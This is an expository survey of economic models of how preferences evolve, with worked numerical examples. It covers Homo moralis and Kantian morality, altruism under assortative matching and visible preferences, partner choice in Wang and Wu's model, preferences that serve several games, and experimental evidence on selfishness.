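Selfish residents lose to mutants who work harder, because half of a hard-working mutant's partners work hard too. Fully Kantian residents lose to mutants who work less, because these mutants gain more from the residents' effort than they give up when they meet each other. The residents' effort is also the best effort for a mutant only when κ is one half. Selfish mutants who enter that population choose an effort of 0.686 and earn 0.470, which is less than the residents' 0.48. The stable population earns more than a selfish one but less than a fully Kantian one.

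The theorem also gives a different result for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 4 and 1, where only mutual defection was stable under hidden preferences and uniform random matching. People still always defect if σ is at most one third. Above that, they cooperate with probability (3σ − 1)/(1 + σ), which is one third for siblings. Each sibling then earns 1.56 on average, instead of the 1 they would get from mutual defection. People always cooperate only if σ is 1.

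Morality makes no difference to behaviour in some situations. If a person's payoff does not depend on anyone else, the action that is best for her is also the best one for everybody to take. In rock-paper-scissors, two people who use the same strategy break even on average, whatever the strategy is, so asking what would happen if both did the same gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another. Homo moralis then plays just like Homo oeconomicus unless κ is exactly 1. In these games selfish people can last even if σ is high. When σ is positive and other people's actions matter, selfishness is generally unstable, though Alger and Weibull's result also requires that selfish residents have only one way of playing and that it differs from what Homo moralis would do.

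### How morality differs from altruism

An altruist cares about her partner's payoff. Homo moralis considers only her own payoff, including what it would be if her partner acted as she does. The two can still behave alike. In the effort game, altruists who value a partner's payoff half as much as their own also choose an effort of 0.8 with each other. Alger shows that in any game of this form, altruists who put weight σ on a partner's payoff choose the same effort as moralists with κ = σ, so neither type can displace the other.

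The moralist and the altruist would react differently to a partner who chose a different effort. If the partner's effort is *y*, the moralist's best reply is 0.667 + 0.167*y* and the altruist's is 0.5 + 0.375*y*. If the partner does nothing, the moralist still chooses 0.667, while the altruist drops to 0.5 because her effort helps only a partner who is also working. If the partner chooses 1, the altruist works slightly harder than the moralist.

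In other games, altruism with the same weight can fail where morality is stable. Alger's example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 1, and σ is one half. If all the residents are altruists who hunt hares, none of them has a reason to change, because an altruist who went after a stag alone would get nothing and her partner would still get one hare. But a few mutants who always hunt stags would meet each other half the time and earn 1.5 on average, while the residents earn 1. Moralists with κ of one half would all hunt stags and earn 3, because even when everyone else hunts hares, going after a stag is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to them and a hare is worth only 1.

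Morality of this kind does not always lead to the good outcome. If σ were one quarter, mutants who hunt stags would earn only 0.75 among residents who hunt hares, so moralists with κ of one quarter could go on hunting hares indefinitely.

A moralist can also be a worse partner than a selfish person. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested to them by Ariel Rubinstein, that can be told as a story about a shared meal. Each of two people brings either food or drink. If both bring food, each earns 0.5. If one brings food and the other drink, the first earns 2 and the second 1. If both bring drink, they earn nothing. In a country where everyone brings food, a selfish visitor brings drink, which earns her 1 and her host 2. A visitor who is Homo kantiensis follows the rule that would be best if both people followed it, which is to bring food 60 per cent of the time. She earns 0.7 on average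 and her host 1.1. Both would have been better off if she had been selfish, or if she had been an altruist, who would also have brought drink.

### When relatives can see each other's preferences

Siblings grow up together and often know fairly well how generous the other is. When people can see each other's preferences like this, the commitment effect returns and adds to the effect of meeting one's own kind. Alger and Weibull studied both effects together for types that differ only in the weight α they put on a partner's payoff.

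Let *s* again be the amount by which a partner's effort rises for each extra unit of one's own. Alger and Weibull's condition for a stable weight can then be written

α = (σ + *s*)/(1 + σ*s*).

When σ = 0, this becomes α = *s*, the earlier result. If the partner does not react, *s* = 0 and α = σ, which is Hamilton's rule. The stable weight is above σ when efforts are strategic complements and below σ when they are substitutes. The table gives the values for the effort game, with *c* = 0.5 for complements and *c* = −0.5 for substitutes. The middle row applies to games in which one person's effort affects the other's payoff but not her best level of effort.

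| | Strangers (σ = 0) | Siblings (σ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Substitutes | −0.20 | 0.23 |

Siblings whose efforts are complements each choose an effort of 0.90 and earn 0.495, more than the 0.48 they would earn if their preferences were hidden. When efforts are substitutes, spite is stable among strangers, but siblings remain somewhat altruistic. The stable degree of morality depends only on σ when preferences are hidden, whereas the stable degree of altruism also depends on the game when preferences are visible. Alger therefore extends the earlier comparison of hunters and gatherers to families. Relatives may have become more generous to each other where people hunted whales together than where they farmed.

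The stable degree of altruism can depend on the details of the game. In a model that Alger and Weibull published in 2010, two adult siblings each work to produce something, with uncertain success, and can then share what they have. In the simulations, siblings were less altruistic in harsh environments, even though sharing saves lives there. People in a harsh environment work harder, so a sibling is more likely to have something to give. Someone slightly less altruistic than the rest can then work a little less and count on help, which lowers the stable degree of altruism.

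### Larger groups

In a group of more than two, Homo moralis in the simplest case imagines each of the others switching to her action independently with probability κ. Suppose every pound that someone pays into a common fund gives each group member 40 pence. A selfish person pays nothing, because she gets back only 40 pence of each pound she puts in. Homo moralis in a group of *n* calculates her return on each pound as £0.40 × (1 + (*n* − 1)κ). If κ is one quarter, this return is 90 pence in a group of six, so she pays nothing, and £1.10 in a group of eight, so she pays in everything she has.

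Alger and Weibull extended their theorem to groups, where a single number is not always enough to describe the matching. Suppose that in groups of three, each of a mutant's two companions is a mutant with probability one half. If the companions' types are independent, as when each child in a family copies a parent separately, both are mutants a quarter of the time. If instead the whole group learns from the same teacher half the time, both might be mutants half the time and neither the rest of the time. Now suppose a project costs each contributor 1 and pays everyone 3, but only if all three contribute, and that no resident contributes. Mutants who always contribute earn 3 × ¼ − 1 = −0.25 on average in the first case and 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 in the second, while residents earn nothing. The stable preference therefore has to consider what happens if none, one or both of a person's companions act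 as she does, weighting each possibility by the probability that a rare mutant would have that many mutant companions.

Economists have begun to use Homo moralis to study markets, where each buyer interacts with all the others. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) ask how a government should tax a polluting product when buyers are moral in this way. They take the degree of morality, κ, as given rather than modeling how it evolves. In a large population, a selfish buyer ignores the damage from her purchase because she bears almost none of it. A moral buyer who knows the damage buys only if the product is worth more to her than its price plus κ times the damage.

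Suppose each unit does £10 of damage and everyone has a κ of 0.3. Buyers already take £3 of the damage into account, so the best tax is £7. But if buyers know that the government returns the tax revenue to the population, the best tax is the full £10. A moral buyer considers what would happen if others bought too, and sees that a £10 tax would return exactly as much to people as the damage costs them. She then has no moral reason to buy less, so only the tax makes her take the damage into account.

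### Small groups that exchange members

The index of assortativity summarises who meets whom in one number, but it leaves out why people meet and what other effects that has. For much of human evolution, people lived in small groups, and a few members moved between groups in each generation. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann model such a population directly in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (2020). In their model, groups can also come into conflict, and people can't see each other's preferences.

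In groups that few people leave, members are often related, which favours morality as it does among siblings. But their children also compete for the same food and places in the group, so a neighbour's success can reduce one's own. The form of the stable preference depends on which kind of success the utility function measures. If it measures fitness, meaning the number of offspring that survive this competition, the stable preference is again a mix of self-interest and Kantian concern.

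When preferences are expressed over material payoffs such as food, selfishness and morality are joined by a third motive, a direct concern for what other group members get. A neighbour's gain can be harmful because the group's resources are limited, but it can also be useful if there is a risk of war, because well-fed neighbours help to defend the group. Group size, migration, the risk of conflict and cultural loyalty determine how strong each motive is. Someone who measured preferences over money could therefore find altruism or spite in people whose preferences over fitness combine only selfishness and morality.

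Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, use the same kind of population to study how the weight on the Kantian part evolves depending on how much people know about each other. When people cannot see each other's preferences, the weight generally evolves to equal the relatedness between those who interact, in line with the Homo moralis theorem.

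If people can see each other's degree of morality, the stable weight κ depends on the game and on how the population is organised. In the effort game with *c* = 0.5, ignoring competition within the group, the stable κ among strangers is about 0.22, compared with 0 when morality is hidden. Among siblings it is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Visibility raises the stable weight among strangers less for morality than for altruism, where the weight was one third, because a moralist's effort responds less to her partner's.

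Alger and Lehmann also consider plastic preferences, which generally allow several stable types. One of these types is fully Kantian towards its own kind and, towards everyone else, uses the weight that would be stable among strangers. In the effort game, people of this type choose an effort of 1 with each other and earn 0.5. Newcomers earn at most 0.46 with them and 0.5 with each other, so even if half their partners are other newcomers, they average at most 0.48. The population therefore reaches the efficient outcome, which was possible with hidden preferences only when σ was 1, but its members treat outsiders worse than they treat each other.

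## What changes when people choose their partners?

In the models so far, a fixed rule determines who meets whom. People may meet at random or tend to meet their own kind, but nobody can turn down a partner or look for a better one, as real people often can. Wang and Wu mention the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who often end a quarrel by moving to another group, and Inuit who moved their tents to the far end of the camp or to a different settlement. If people can leave, their preferences affect whom they deal with as well as how they act.

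### When the tendency to meet one's own kind evolves

The Homo moralis theorem takes the index of assortativity, σ, as given, but people's tendency to match with others of their own type may depend on genes and upbringing. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, let this tendency evolve too, and the theorem no longer held. Behaviour was unstable if it was Pareto-inefficient or not a Nash equilibrium of the material game.

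The effort game with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 shows why. With σ fixed at one half, moralists with a κ of one half earn 0.48 and can resist selfish newcomers, because half of the newcomers' partners are selfish too. But if selfish newcomers mixed with everybody, they would almost always meet residents, and would earn 0.49 by choosing an effort of 0.7. Residents who choose the Nash equilibrium effort of 0.667 are safe from these newcomers but earn only 0.444. Newcomers who deal only with each other and choose an effort of 1 would earn 0.5.

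According to Wang and Wu, Kantians can survive in Newton's model if they match only with one another, because selfish newcomers then never meet them and cannot profit from their effort. The degree of sorting can also change the number of stable equilibria. Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Preference Evolution in Different Matching Markets*, found several when matching was close to random and only one when it was strongly assortative.

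### Choosing by visible labels

People can seek out partners who share their preferences only if they can recognize them. Wu (2019), in *Labelling, homophily and preference evolution*, studied visible labels, such as language, customs or origin, that are imperfectly linked to hidden preferences. In the model, a person meets someone with the same label with probability σ and a random member of the population otherwise.

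People who choose partners with their own label may still meet people with different preferences, because labels can be wrong. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a mutant and everyone's label is right 90 per cent of the time. More than 99 per cent of the people with the mutants' label are then mislabelled residents. Mutants hardly ever meet each other, however strongly people prefer their own label, so selfishness is stable in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

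Wu finds that a discriminating type is stable if labels are never wrong. It plays efficiently with its own kind and holds everyone else to the lowest payoff it can. Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating residents did not have to play efficiently, and could last even if they cooperated with each other only one time in ten and earned 1.19. That is no longer true when people tend to meet others with their own label. In the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 2, 0, 4 and 1, mutants who cooperate with each other average 1 + σ, so they earn more than those residents once σ is above 0.19.

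Newcomers who can pass for residents do better still. Suppose one newcomer in five carries the residents' label, and all residents carry it too. The newcomers with that label earn 4 from residents who cooperate with anyone who looks like a resident. The other newcomers earn 1 from residents and 2 from each other. Newcomers as a whole average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (1 + σ), which is more than the residents' 2 if σ is above one half. Selfish residents are also vulnerable, because newcomers who recognise each other's label can cooperate and average more than 1. Wu takes the labels as given, so nobody in the model can choose one.

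### Partners who can leave

Wang and Wu remove the matching rule. In their model, a very large population sorts itself into pairs, and each pair agrees on how to play. The agreement may include a coin toss, for example to decide who gets the better role. It must be self-enforcing, meaning that each person wants to keep it if the other does. An outcome is stable if every agreement is self-enforcing and no two people would both rather leave their partners and make a self-enforcing agreement with each other. People judge agreements and partners by their subjective payoffs, and their material payoffs then determine which type spreads.

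The test is more demanding than resistance to rare mutants. A type is dominant if it earns at least as much as any rival in every stable outcome, however common either of them is. A type loses to a rival if the rival earns at least as much in every stable outcome, however common either of them is, and more in some.

Being able to leave weakens the commitment effect. In the earlier hawk-dove game, committed hawks earned 4 from selfish people, who could do no better than give way and earn nothing. Two selfish people matched with hawks can now leave, pair up and toss a coin to decide who plays hawk. They average 2 each, and neither wants to break the agreement, because the dove would earn −1 by fighting and the hawk would earn 2 instead of 4 by holding back. The hawks are left with each other and earn −1. Being able to leave also removes bad conventions. In the coordination game, two selfish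 people whose partners play B earn 1 each, so they would leave to play A together and earn 2.

### Where selfishness and concern for the total fail

Selfish people do well in those games because an efficient agreement, one that makes the pair's total payoff as high as possible, is self-enforcing for them. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, no efficient agreement is self-enforcing for selfish people. The example can be told as a story about a job that takes only one person, and the table shows what a person earns.

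| | Partner does the job | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| She does the job | 3 | 2 |
| She does not | 8 | 3 |

A selfish person never does the job, whatever her partner does, so selfish pairs earn 3 each. Tossing a coin for the job would earn them 5 each on average, but the loser would refuse to do it. Changing partners does not help, since another selfish person would refuse too. Selfishness therefore loses to any type whose members pair up with each other and take turns.

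People who care only about the pair's total have the opposite problem. They do the job whenever their partner does not, which makes the total 10 however it is divided. They are content to do it every time for someone who never does, and they have no reason to leave because no other partner could offer a higher total. If a fifth of these people are in such pairs and the rest take turns with each other, they average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. If the type that never does the job for them is equally common and its remaining members also take turns with each other, that type averages 5.6.

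Concern for the total payoff is dominant if every efficient outcome divides that payoff equally. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 3.9 while the cooperator earns nothing. A cooperator who cares about the total values her pair with a defector at 3.9 and a pair with another cooperator at 4, so she leaves the defector. Under random matching, defectors would exploit her and spread.

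Ordinary altruism does not solve the problem either. An altruist who values her partner's payoff half as much as her own will do the job in the example, because 2 + 4 is more than 3 + 1.5. If the job earned her partner only 4.5, she would not do it, even though it would raise the pair's total from 6 to 6.5. Wang and Wu show that for every weight between 0 and 1 there is some game in which altruists similarly fail to reach the highest total payoff.

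### Two preferences that rank their goals

Wang and Wu found two types that are dominant in every game with a finite set of actions if preferences are visible. Both put one goal before another instead of weighing them against each other.

They call the first type morally constrained selfish. Someone of this type wants as much as possible for herself, but only if the pair reaches the highest total, and any other result is worth nothing to her. In the job game, two such people can toss a coin to decide who does the job. The loser does it because that is worth 2 to her, while leaving it undone is worth 0. If two people of this type are each stuck with a partner who never does the job, they will leave and pair with each other, so people of this type average at least 5. No pair can earn more than 10, so the whole population cannot average more than 5, and no rival type can do better. The same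 argument works in other games, with half the highest total in place of 5.

A person of the other type, called parochial efficient, values the pair's total, but only if her partner is of her own type. She places no value on a match with anyone else, whatever he does, so she leaves him for a partner of her own type, and together they reach the highest total. If one of them does the job every time, the other gets the 8, but both belong to the same type, so the type still averages 5. Outsiders have to pair with each other, so they cannot average more than 5 either.

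A preference also has to lead to efficient play among those who share it. Wang and Wu prove that a type loses to parochial efficient people if the agreement that gives two of its members the highest total utility is inefficient. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's similar result for random matching left games like the narrow bridge with no stable outcome. But in Wang and Wu's model, even selfish people at the bridge can toss a coin to decide who goes first and average 2 each.

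### When the partner's type is hidden

Wang and Wu then let people see only labels, which show how likely someone is to be of each type. Two people can still leave their partners for each other, but an offer meant for one type may attract others with the same label. Wang and Wu therefore count an offer as worth making only if both people would gain no matter what those others did.

This condition can trap morally constrained people. At the narrow bridge, someone who pushes ahead earns 3 if their partner gives way, and the partner earns 1. If both do the same thing, they earn nothing. Suppose some people are rivals, who always push ahead of non-rivals but are happy to take either role with each other. Everyone with a red badge is a rival. Among people with blue badges, a quarter are morally constrained and the rest are rivals. Reds pair with blues and push ahead, so the morally constrained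 earn 1.

Two morally constrained people could average 2 by leaving their current partners and tossing a coin together. But three quarters of the people with blue badges are rivals, who could accept the offer and push ahead whatever the coin decided, leaving a morally constrained partner with 0.5 on average. A morally constrained person can therefore expect only ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.875 from the offer, so she stays where she is. Rivals average about 2.1. Wang and Wu prove that the morally constrained type loses in all games like this one, where efficient play requires two different roles with unequal payoffs and only one such pair of roles exists.

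A parochial efficient person with a blue badge would leave her present partner, who is worth nothing to her. Someone else with a blue badge has a one in four chance of being her own type, which would be worth 4 to her, and is otherwise also worth nothing. By her own standards, she has nothing to lose by switching. Wang and Wu prove that in every stable outcome, people of this type pair only with others who share their label, play efficiently and earn on average half the highest total payoff. Outsiders may remain among them but earn no more than they do.

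She is willing to leave because she is indifferent to outsiders. In the 2023 version of their article, Wang and Wu also considered people who valued the total payoff with any partner but got extra satisfaction from being with their own kind. This weaker preference was stable when others could see it. When it was hidden, it was unstable in a large class of games, because these people still had something to lose by leaving an outsider.

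Selfishness wins under random matching when preferences are hidden, but it is not dominant once people can choose partners. However, only preferences are hidden in the model, not conduct. People know what agreements others have made, and labels already reflect whatever those agreements reveal. Everyone with a given label must also want to keep the agreement, so in a stable outcome no one promises to cooperate and then secretly defects.

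### Free search and closed groups

People in this model lose nothing by changing partners, and the results could change if they did. Suppose that each change takes 0.5 off a person's material payoff, and that morally constrained residents already average 5 in the job game. A few parochial newcomers who start out paired with residents would leave to find each other, and would then average 4.5 instead of the 5 they could have earned by staying. A loss from switching could also protect exploiters. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoff of 3.9, a cooperator who cares about the total payoff gains only 0.1 by her own standards when she leaves a defector, so a small loss from switching would keep her there.

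The 2023 version described the parochial preference as a morality in which "we is greater than me". The 2026 version calls its parochial part selfishness at the level of the group. That seems the better description, because people of this type give no weight to what happens to outsiders. Unlike Herold and Kuzmics's residents, they do not punish outsiders, but they will abandon a cooperative outsider for an equally cooperative member of their own type.

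Not every stable population is closed in this way. In another of Wang and Wu's examples, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 1. The population is split evenly between two visible types, and people value a partner's payoff as much as their own only if the partner is of the other type. Everyone pairs with someone of the other type, cooperates and earns 4. If one type becomes more common, its surplus members have to pair with each other, and they defect and earn 3, so the balance returns. No rare newcomer of any other type can earn more than 4.

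## Can one preference serve in many different games?

Wang and Wu's two winning types do well in every game they might face, but most of the preferences described so far suit only one game. In the effort game with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, an altruist who values her partner's payoff a third as much as her own earns about 0.002 more among selfish people than they earn from each other. In the market with two firms (*c* = −0.5), the same altruist earns 0.157 among selfish owners, who earn 0.160 from each other. She loses more in the market than she gains in the effort game, so if people play both games equally often, selfish people do better overall.

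Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, warn that a preference may succeed in a model of a single game but fail when people play many, just as a virus can take over a monoculture but not a natural ecosystem. A separate preference for every game would avoid this problem, but it would lose the flexibility that makes inherited goals more useful than inherited actions. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, showed that people whose utility tracks their expected number of offspring can adapt quickly to choices whose odds they don't know. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober likewise note that learning is most obviously useful when people face several situations.

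### Bargaining and giving

Güth and Napel's population plays both the ultimatum game, in which the responder can reject the proposer's offer, as in Huck and Oechssler's model, and the dictator game, in which she has to take whatever the proposer gives her. A coin toss decides who proposes. People differ in how much they dislike unequal shares, and each can see the other's level of aversion. If the sum is 1, a responder with an aversion of *i* loses *i* times the square root of the gap between the two shares. With an aversion of 1, she rejects any offer below 41 per cent of the sum.

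Aversion to inequality raises a responder's payoff in the ultimatum game, because proposers offer more to someone who would otherwise refuse. In the dictator game, an aversion strong enough to make a person share only lowers her payoff. If people could have a separate aversion for each game, proposers would end up offering at least a quarter of the sum in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. Güth and Napel find such a separation implausible, so they also study people who have one aversion for both games.

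The outcome then depends on how proposers feel about being ahead. Suppose first that each further bit of inequality bothers a proposer less than the last, so she gives either half or as little as she can get away with. Aversion stops growing at about 0.35, because anyone more averse would switch to offering half. Ultimatum proposers then offer 25 per cent and dictators give nothing, however often people play each game.

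Now suppose that each increase in the gap bothers her more than the last, so that her discomfort is *i*/4 times the square of the gap. The mix of games then matters.

| Share of ultimatum games | Stable aversion | Ultimatum offer | Dictator's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80.5% | 1 | 41% | 0 |
| 85% | 2.4 | 48% | 29% |
| 90% | 4.3 | 49% | 38% |

Below the threshold, aversion stays at the highest level that does not make dictators generous. Above it, people gain so often from being demanding responders that a stronger aversion leaves them better off overall, even though it also makes them give money away as dictators. Their generosity towards people with no power is a side effect of their tough bargaining in ultimatum games. This generosity appears only if at least four in five meetings are ultimatum games, and only with the second kind of discomfort. Güth and Napel offer no evidence about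 which kind people feel.

They also add a third person, who has no say but may receive part of the sum. If the responder dislikes being better off than this person, but not enough to demand something for them, the proposer has to offer her more to compensate. Selection therefore favours a mild concern for the powerless person, though this concern never brings that person anything. In the long run the proposer and the responder each take half.

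Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, keep the two games and replace inequality aversion with a preference that also depends on intentions. A person has a reciprocity strength *ρ* and an equity concern *ε* between 0 and 1. The equity concern determines how much of her reciprocity still applies when the other person has not chosen to be kind or unkind. A responder judges an ultimatum offer that the proposer chose, so her full *ρ* counts. A dictator faces someone who has done nothing, so only the product *ερ* counts, and she gives

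½(1 − 1/(*ερ*))

if *ερ* is above 1 and nothing otherwise.

Selection now raises *ρ* to the highest value the model allows and keeps *ε* so low that *ερ* is at most 1. Whatever the mix of the two games, people split almost equally in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game. One preference works as well as two separate ones would, because people respond to whether the other person acted intentionally, and this differs between the games. Berninghaus and colleagues concede that this may not be surprising, since the preference has two adjustable parts and there are only two games.

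Berninghaus and colleagues therefore also assume that everyone has at least some minimum concern for equity. If that minimum is 0.25, reciprocity stops rising at 4, because anything stronger would make dictators generous. Ultimatum proposers then offer 41 per cent and dictators still give nothing. But if ultimatum games make up more than about 89 per cent of meetings, slightly more reciprocal people do better, and reciprocity rises until people share almost equally in both games. This threshold is close to 100 per cent when the minimum is near 0 and falls to 83 per cent when the minimum is 1. (Berninghaus and colleagues print 0.838 for the last figure, but their formula gives 0.828.) With either inequality aversion or limited reciprocity, dictators become generous only if a large majority of people's meetings involve bargaining.

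### Reciprocity towards types of people

One preference can also suit several games if it treats selfish and generous people differently. In *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, Sethi and Somanathan (2001) studied people who want selfish partners to do badly and sufficiently altruistic ones to do well. They proved that such people can invade a selfish population in a class of aggregative games, where a person's payoff depends on her own action and the total of everyone's actions. This holds whether people meet at random or tend to meet their own kind.

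In their formula, a person with altruism *a* and reciprocity *r* puts a weight of

(*a* + *r*(*a*′ − *a*))/(1 + *r*)

on the payoff of someone with altruism *a*′. If *a* is 0.4 and *r* is 3, she puts a weight of 0.1 on the payoff of her own type and −0.2 on that of a selfish person. In the market with two firms, she is therefore spiteful towards selfish owners and earns 0.161 against them, a little more than the 0.160 they earn from each other. With her own type she holds back output slightly, and both earn 0.161. The unconditional spite described earlier also spread in this market, but left everybody with 0.156.

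These weights work less well in the joint project. A lone reciprocator who wishes her selfish partners ill works less, and they respond by working less too. She earns 0.440, while they earn 0.444 from each other. Once reciprocators were common, they could resist selfish newcomers, since they would earn 0.452 from each other and a selfish newcomer would earn 0.433. But they could not enter a selfish population one at a time. A result about a class of games therefore does not guarantee that the same degree of reciprocity is an advantage in every game a person plays.

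The advantage in the market also requires that selfish people can recognise a reciprocator and retreat. Sethi and Somanathan's survey, *Understanding reciprocity*, lists a related condition: among people who meet only sporadically, reciprocity can be stable if the readiness to punish selfish acts induces opportunists to cooperate. Long-term relationships can also support reciprocal behaviour, but they support a vast range of other behaviour too.

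### When are preferences worth having?

A person who maximises a utility function has to predict her partner's action and find her best reply, while someone who always takes the same action avoids that work. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton let both kinds of people compete in the effort game. Maximisers differ in the weight they put on a partner's payoff. Each player can see her partner's weight or fixed action.

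Fixed actions block the commitment effect. If every firm produces 0.4 whatever its rival does, a spiteful owner gains nothing by expanding, because no rival cuts its output in response. But a population of spiteful maximisers can also last. When their weight is the stable −0.2, they produce 0.417 each, and an owner who always produces 0.417 earns the same as they do. Neither kind of population can drive out every newcomer, because some newcomers always earn as much as the incumbents.

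If working out a best reply lowers fitness even slightly, it breaks these ties. In a single game, the only stable strategy is then to play the selfish equilibrium action every time without thinking, so the altruism and spite in Bester and Güth's model disappear.

When people play several games, fixed actions have a disadvantage, because a person needs one for each game and must recognise which game she is in. A maximiser needs only one weight. Suppose people play the joint project and the market game equally often. If everyone is a maximiser, the stable weight is about 0.15, between the 0.33 of the joint project and the −0.20 of the market game. It leans towards altruism because people put more effort into the joint project and have more at stake in it. Altruism would evolve even if only 30 per cent of meetings were joint projects.

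A newcomer with the best fixed action for each game would earn about 0.0014 more per meeting than these residents, but she fails if remembering a second action lowers her payoff by more than that. This agrees with the simulations of DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which populations of ten people settled on maximising, for every tested mix of the two games, once each number a strategy needed lowered its payoff by 0.0015.

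| Situation | What evolves |
|---|---|
| One game, and thinking has any cost | The selfish equilibrium action |
| Two nearly identical games, or one game almost all the time | One fixed action for both |
| Two different games, and extra actions cost nothing | The selfish equilibrium action for each game |
| Two different games, and extra actions have a moderate cost | Cycles between selfish maximisers and people with fixed actions |
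| Two different games, and extra actions have a high cost | Maximisers who care about others' payoffs |

In the simulations, maximising led to the highest total payoffs when up to 70 per cent of meetings were market games. When 90 per cent were market games, it led to nearly the lowest, because spite evolved.

The weak point is that each extra action had to cost about 150 times as much as the ability to work out best replies, which DiGiovanni and colleagues admit may look unrealistic. They argue that a person acquires the ability to reason once, but has to learn every new rule and recognise when it applies. Their model assumes both costs, and nobody has measured them.

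The same reasoning weakens the secret handshake, because treating residents and one's own kind differently is more complicated than always doing one thing. If this complexity lowers a mutant's payoff at all, she earns less than residents who always play the selfish equilibrium action, because while mutants are rare she meets too few of her own kind to make up the difference. Inefficient outcomes can then last even when everyone's preferences are visible.

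### Tastes that correct for mistakes

Preferences that nobody else can see can also serve in many games, if people make mistakes. In *Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos, 2024), a person meets a range of situations and in each chooses whether to act, for example whether to tell the truth. The better an option seems to her, the more likely she is to choose it, but she sometimes chooses the worse one. She can also have a taste for acting, which adds the same amount to the subjective payoff of acting in every situation.

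Suppose that telling the truth earns 1 more than lying in 80 per cent of situations and 1 less in the rest. Someone who compares only the material payoffs, and judges correctly 73 per cent of the time, gains 0.53 on average compared with always lying. If she also has a taste for honesty worth 1.8, she tells the truth 94 per cent of the time when that earns more and 69 per cent of the time when it earns less, and her average gain rises to 0.62. The taste helps because it reduces her mistakes in the common situations, though it adds mistakes in the rare ones. If she never made mistakes, the best taste would be none. The advantage remains under random matching and hidden preferences because it comes from her own choices, not from other people's reactions.

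People may also be unsure what others will do. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke let choice rules compete, each combining a goal with a way of forming beliefs. Some players care about their material payoff, and others about regret, meaning how much less they got than they could have got against the same choice by the other player. Some believe the other player is equally likely to take either action, while others form no such belief and choose the action whose worst case is best. Galeazzi and Franke drew 100,000 two-player games at random, each with two actions per player and payoffs from 0 to 10, and calculated what each rule earned against every other.

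Regret helps people who have no idea what the other player will do. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, either action could earn nothing, so someone who looks only at payoffs tosses a coin. Someone who looks at regret plays A, because she could miss 1 by playing A but 2 by playing B. Across the random games, when the other player was guided by regret, people guided by regret earned 6.66 on average and people guided by payoffs earned 6.49. Galeazzi and Franke prove that people with no idea what the other player will do also earn more on average with regret when the games' payoffs are drawn from other distributions.

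For people who consider both actions equally likely, the two goals always lead to the same choice, so selection cannot directly favour one over the other. But when goals and beliefs could mutate separately, regret still spread to 69 per cent of the population. A person who tries to minimise regret does well whichever belief a mutation gives her, while a person who cares about payoffs does badly if she becomes unsure.

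Concern for others did poorly in this environment. Altruists who considered both actions equally likely earned 7.15 against each other, but people guided by regret earned 7.49 against those altruists. Nobody in the model can recognise an altruist, so altruism has no commitment effect.

The advantage of regret is less secure in games with up to ten actions. People with precise beliefs then do better than people without them, whichever goal they have, so regret wins only if some situations leave every type of person unsure. A few such situations are enough, but regret's lead is then only about 0.002 points per game. Unlike people in most models of preference evolution, the players don't work out what others want or learn how others usually behave.

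In *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (Pin and Rozzi, 2026), a taste for conformity corrects false beliefs about oneself. Each person chooses an effort. Others' efforts don't affect her material payoff, which falls with the square of the distance between her own effort and the level that is best for her. Some people are wrong about their own best level, and some want to be close to the average effort of their peers. A person who believes her best level is *m* and puts a weight *w* on conformity chooses (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*, where *a* is her peers' average effort.

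Suppose a woman's best effort is 10 but she thinks it is 5. Half her peers are like her, the other half have a best effort of 12, and all choose what is best for them, so their average is 11. If she puts a weight of five sixths on conformity, she chooses 1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × 11 = 10, her best effort. Anyone with the same false belief and a different weight earns less, so this weight is stable among people who share her mistake. For people who know their best level, the stable weight is zero.

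As in He and Libgober's examples, the false belief can last because experience does not contradict it. Here, however, nobody else has to observe the belief. The woman earns as much as someone who knows the truth, so selection does not remove her error. Conformity becomes more useful if more of her peers resemble her. If 80 per cent of them do, their average is 10.4 and the stable weight rises to 0.93. Conformity is useless if her peers' behaviour would pull her further from her best level than her own belief does.

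Pin and Rozzi also calculate what people would pay to see what their peers do. The amount is the square of the error in their belief about themselves, so this woman would pay 25. A platform that shows people how others behave could therefore charge more to people whose beliefs about themselves are less accurate.

Each person in the model has only one task, and the right weight to put on her peers' effort depends on how wrong she is about that task. If the woman also had a task for which she knew her best effort was 10, and her peers again averaged 11, a weight of five sixths on their average would lead her to choose 10.83. She would earn about 0.7 less than someone who ignored her peers.

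## Do people have the preferences the models predict?

The models show which preferences could last under given conditions. Experiments provide strong evidence that people are not purely selfish, mixed evidence that their preferences have the form the models predict, and mostly indirect evidence that selection produced those preferences.

### Are people selfish?

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which anonymous strangers play once for money. In the dictator game, many people give something to a recipient who cannot respond, most often half the sum. Responders in the ultimatum game turn down low offers, and proposers tend to offer more than the minimum they think the responder would accept. Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. So not everyone wants only as much money as possible, though some people may.

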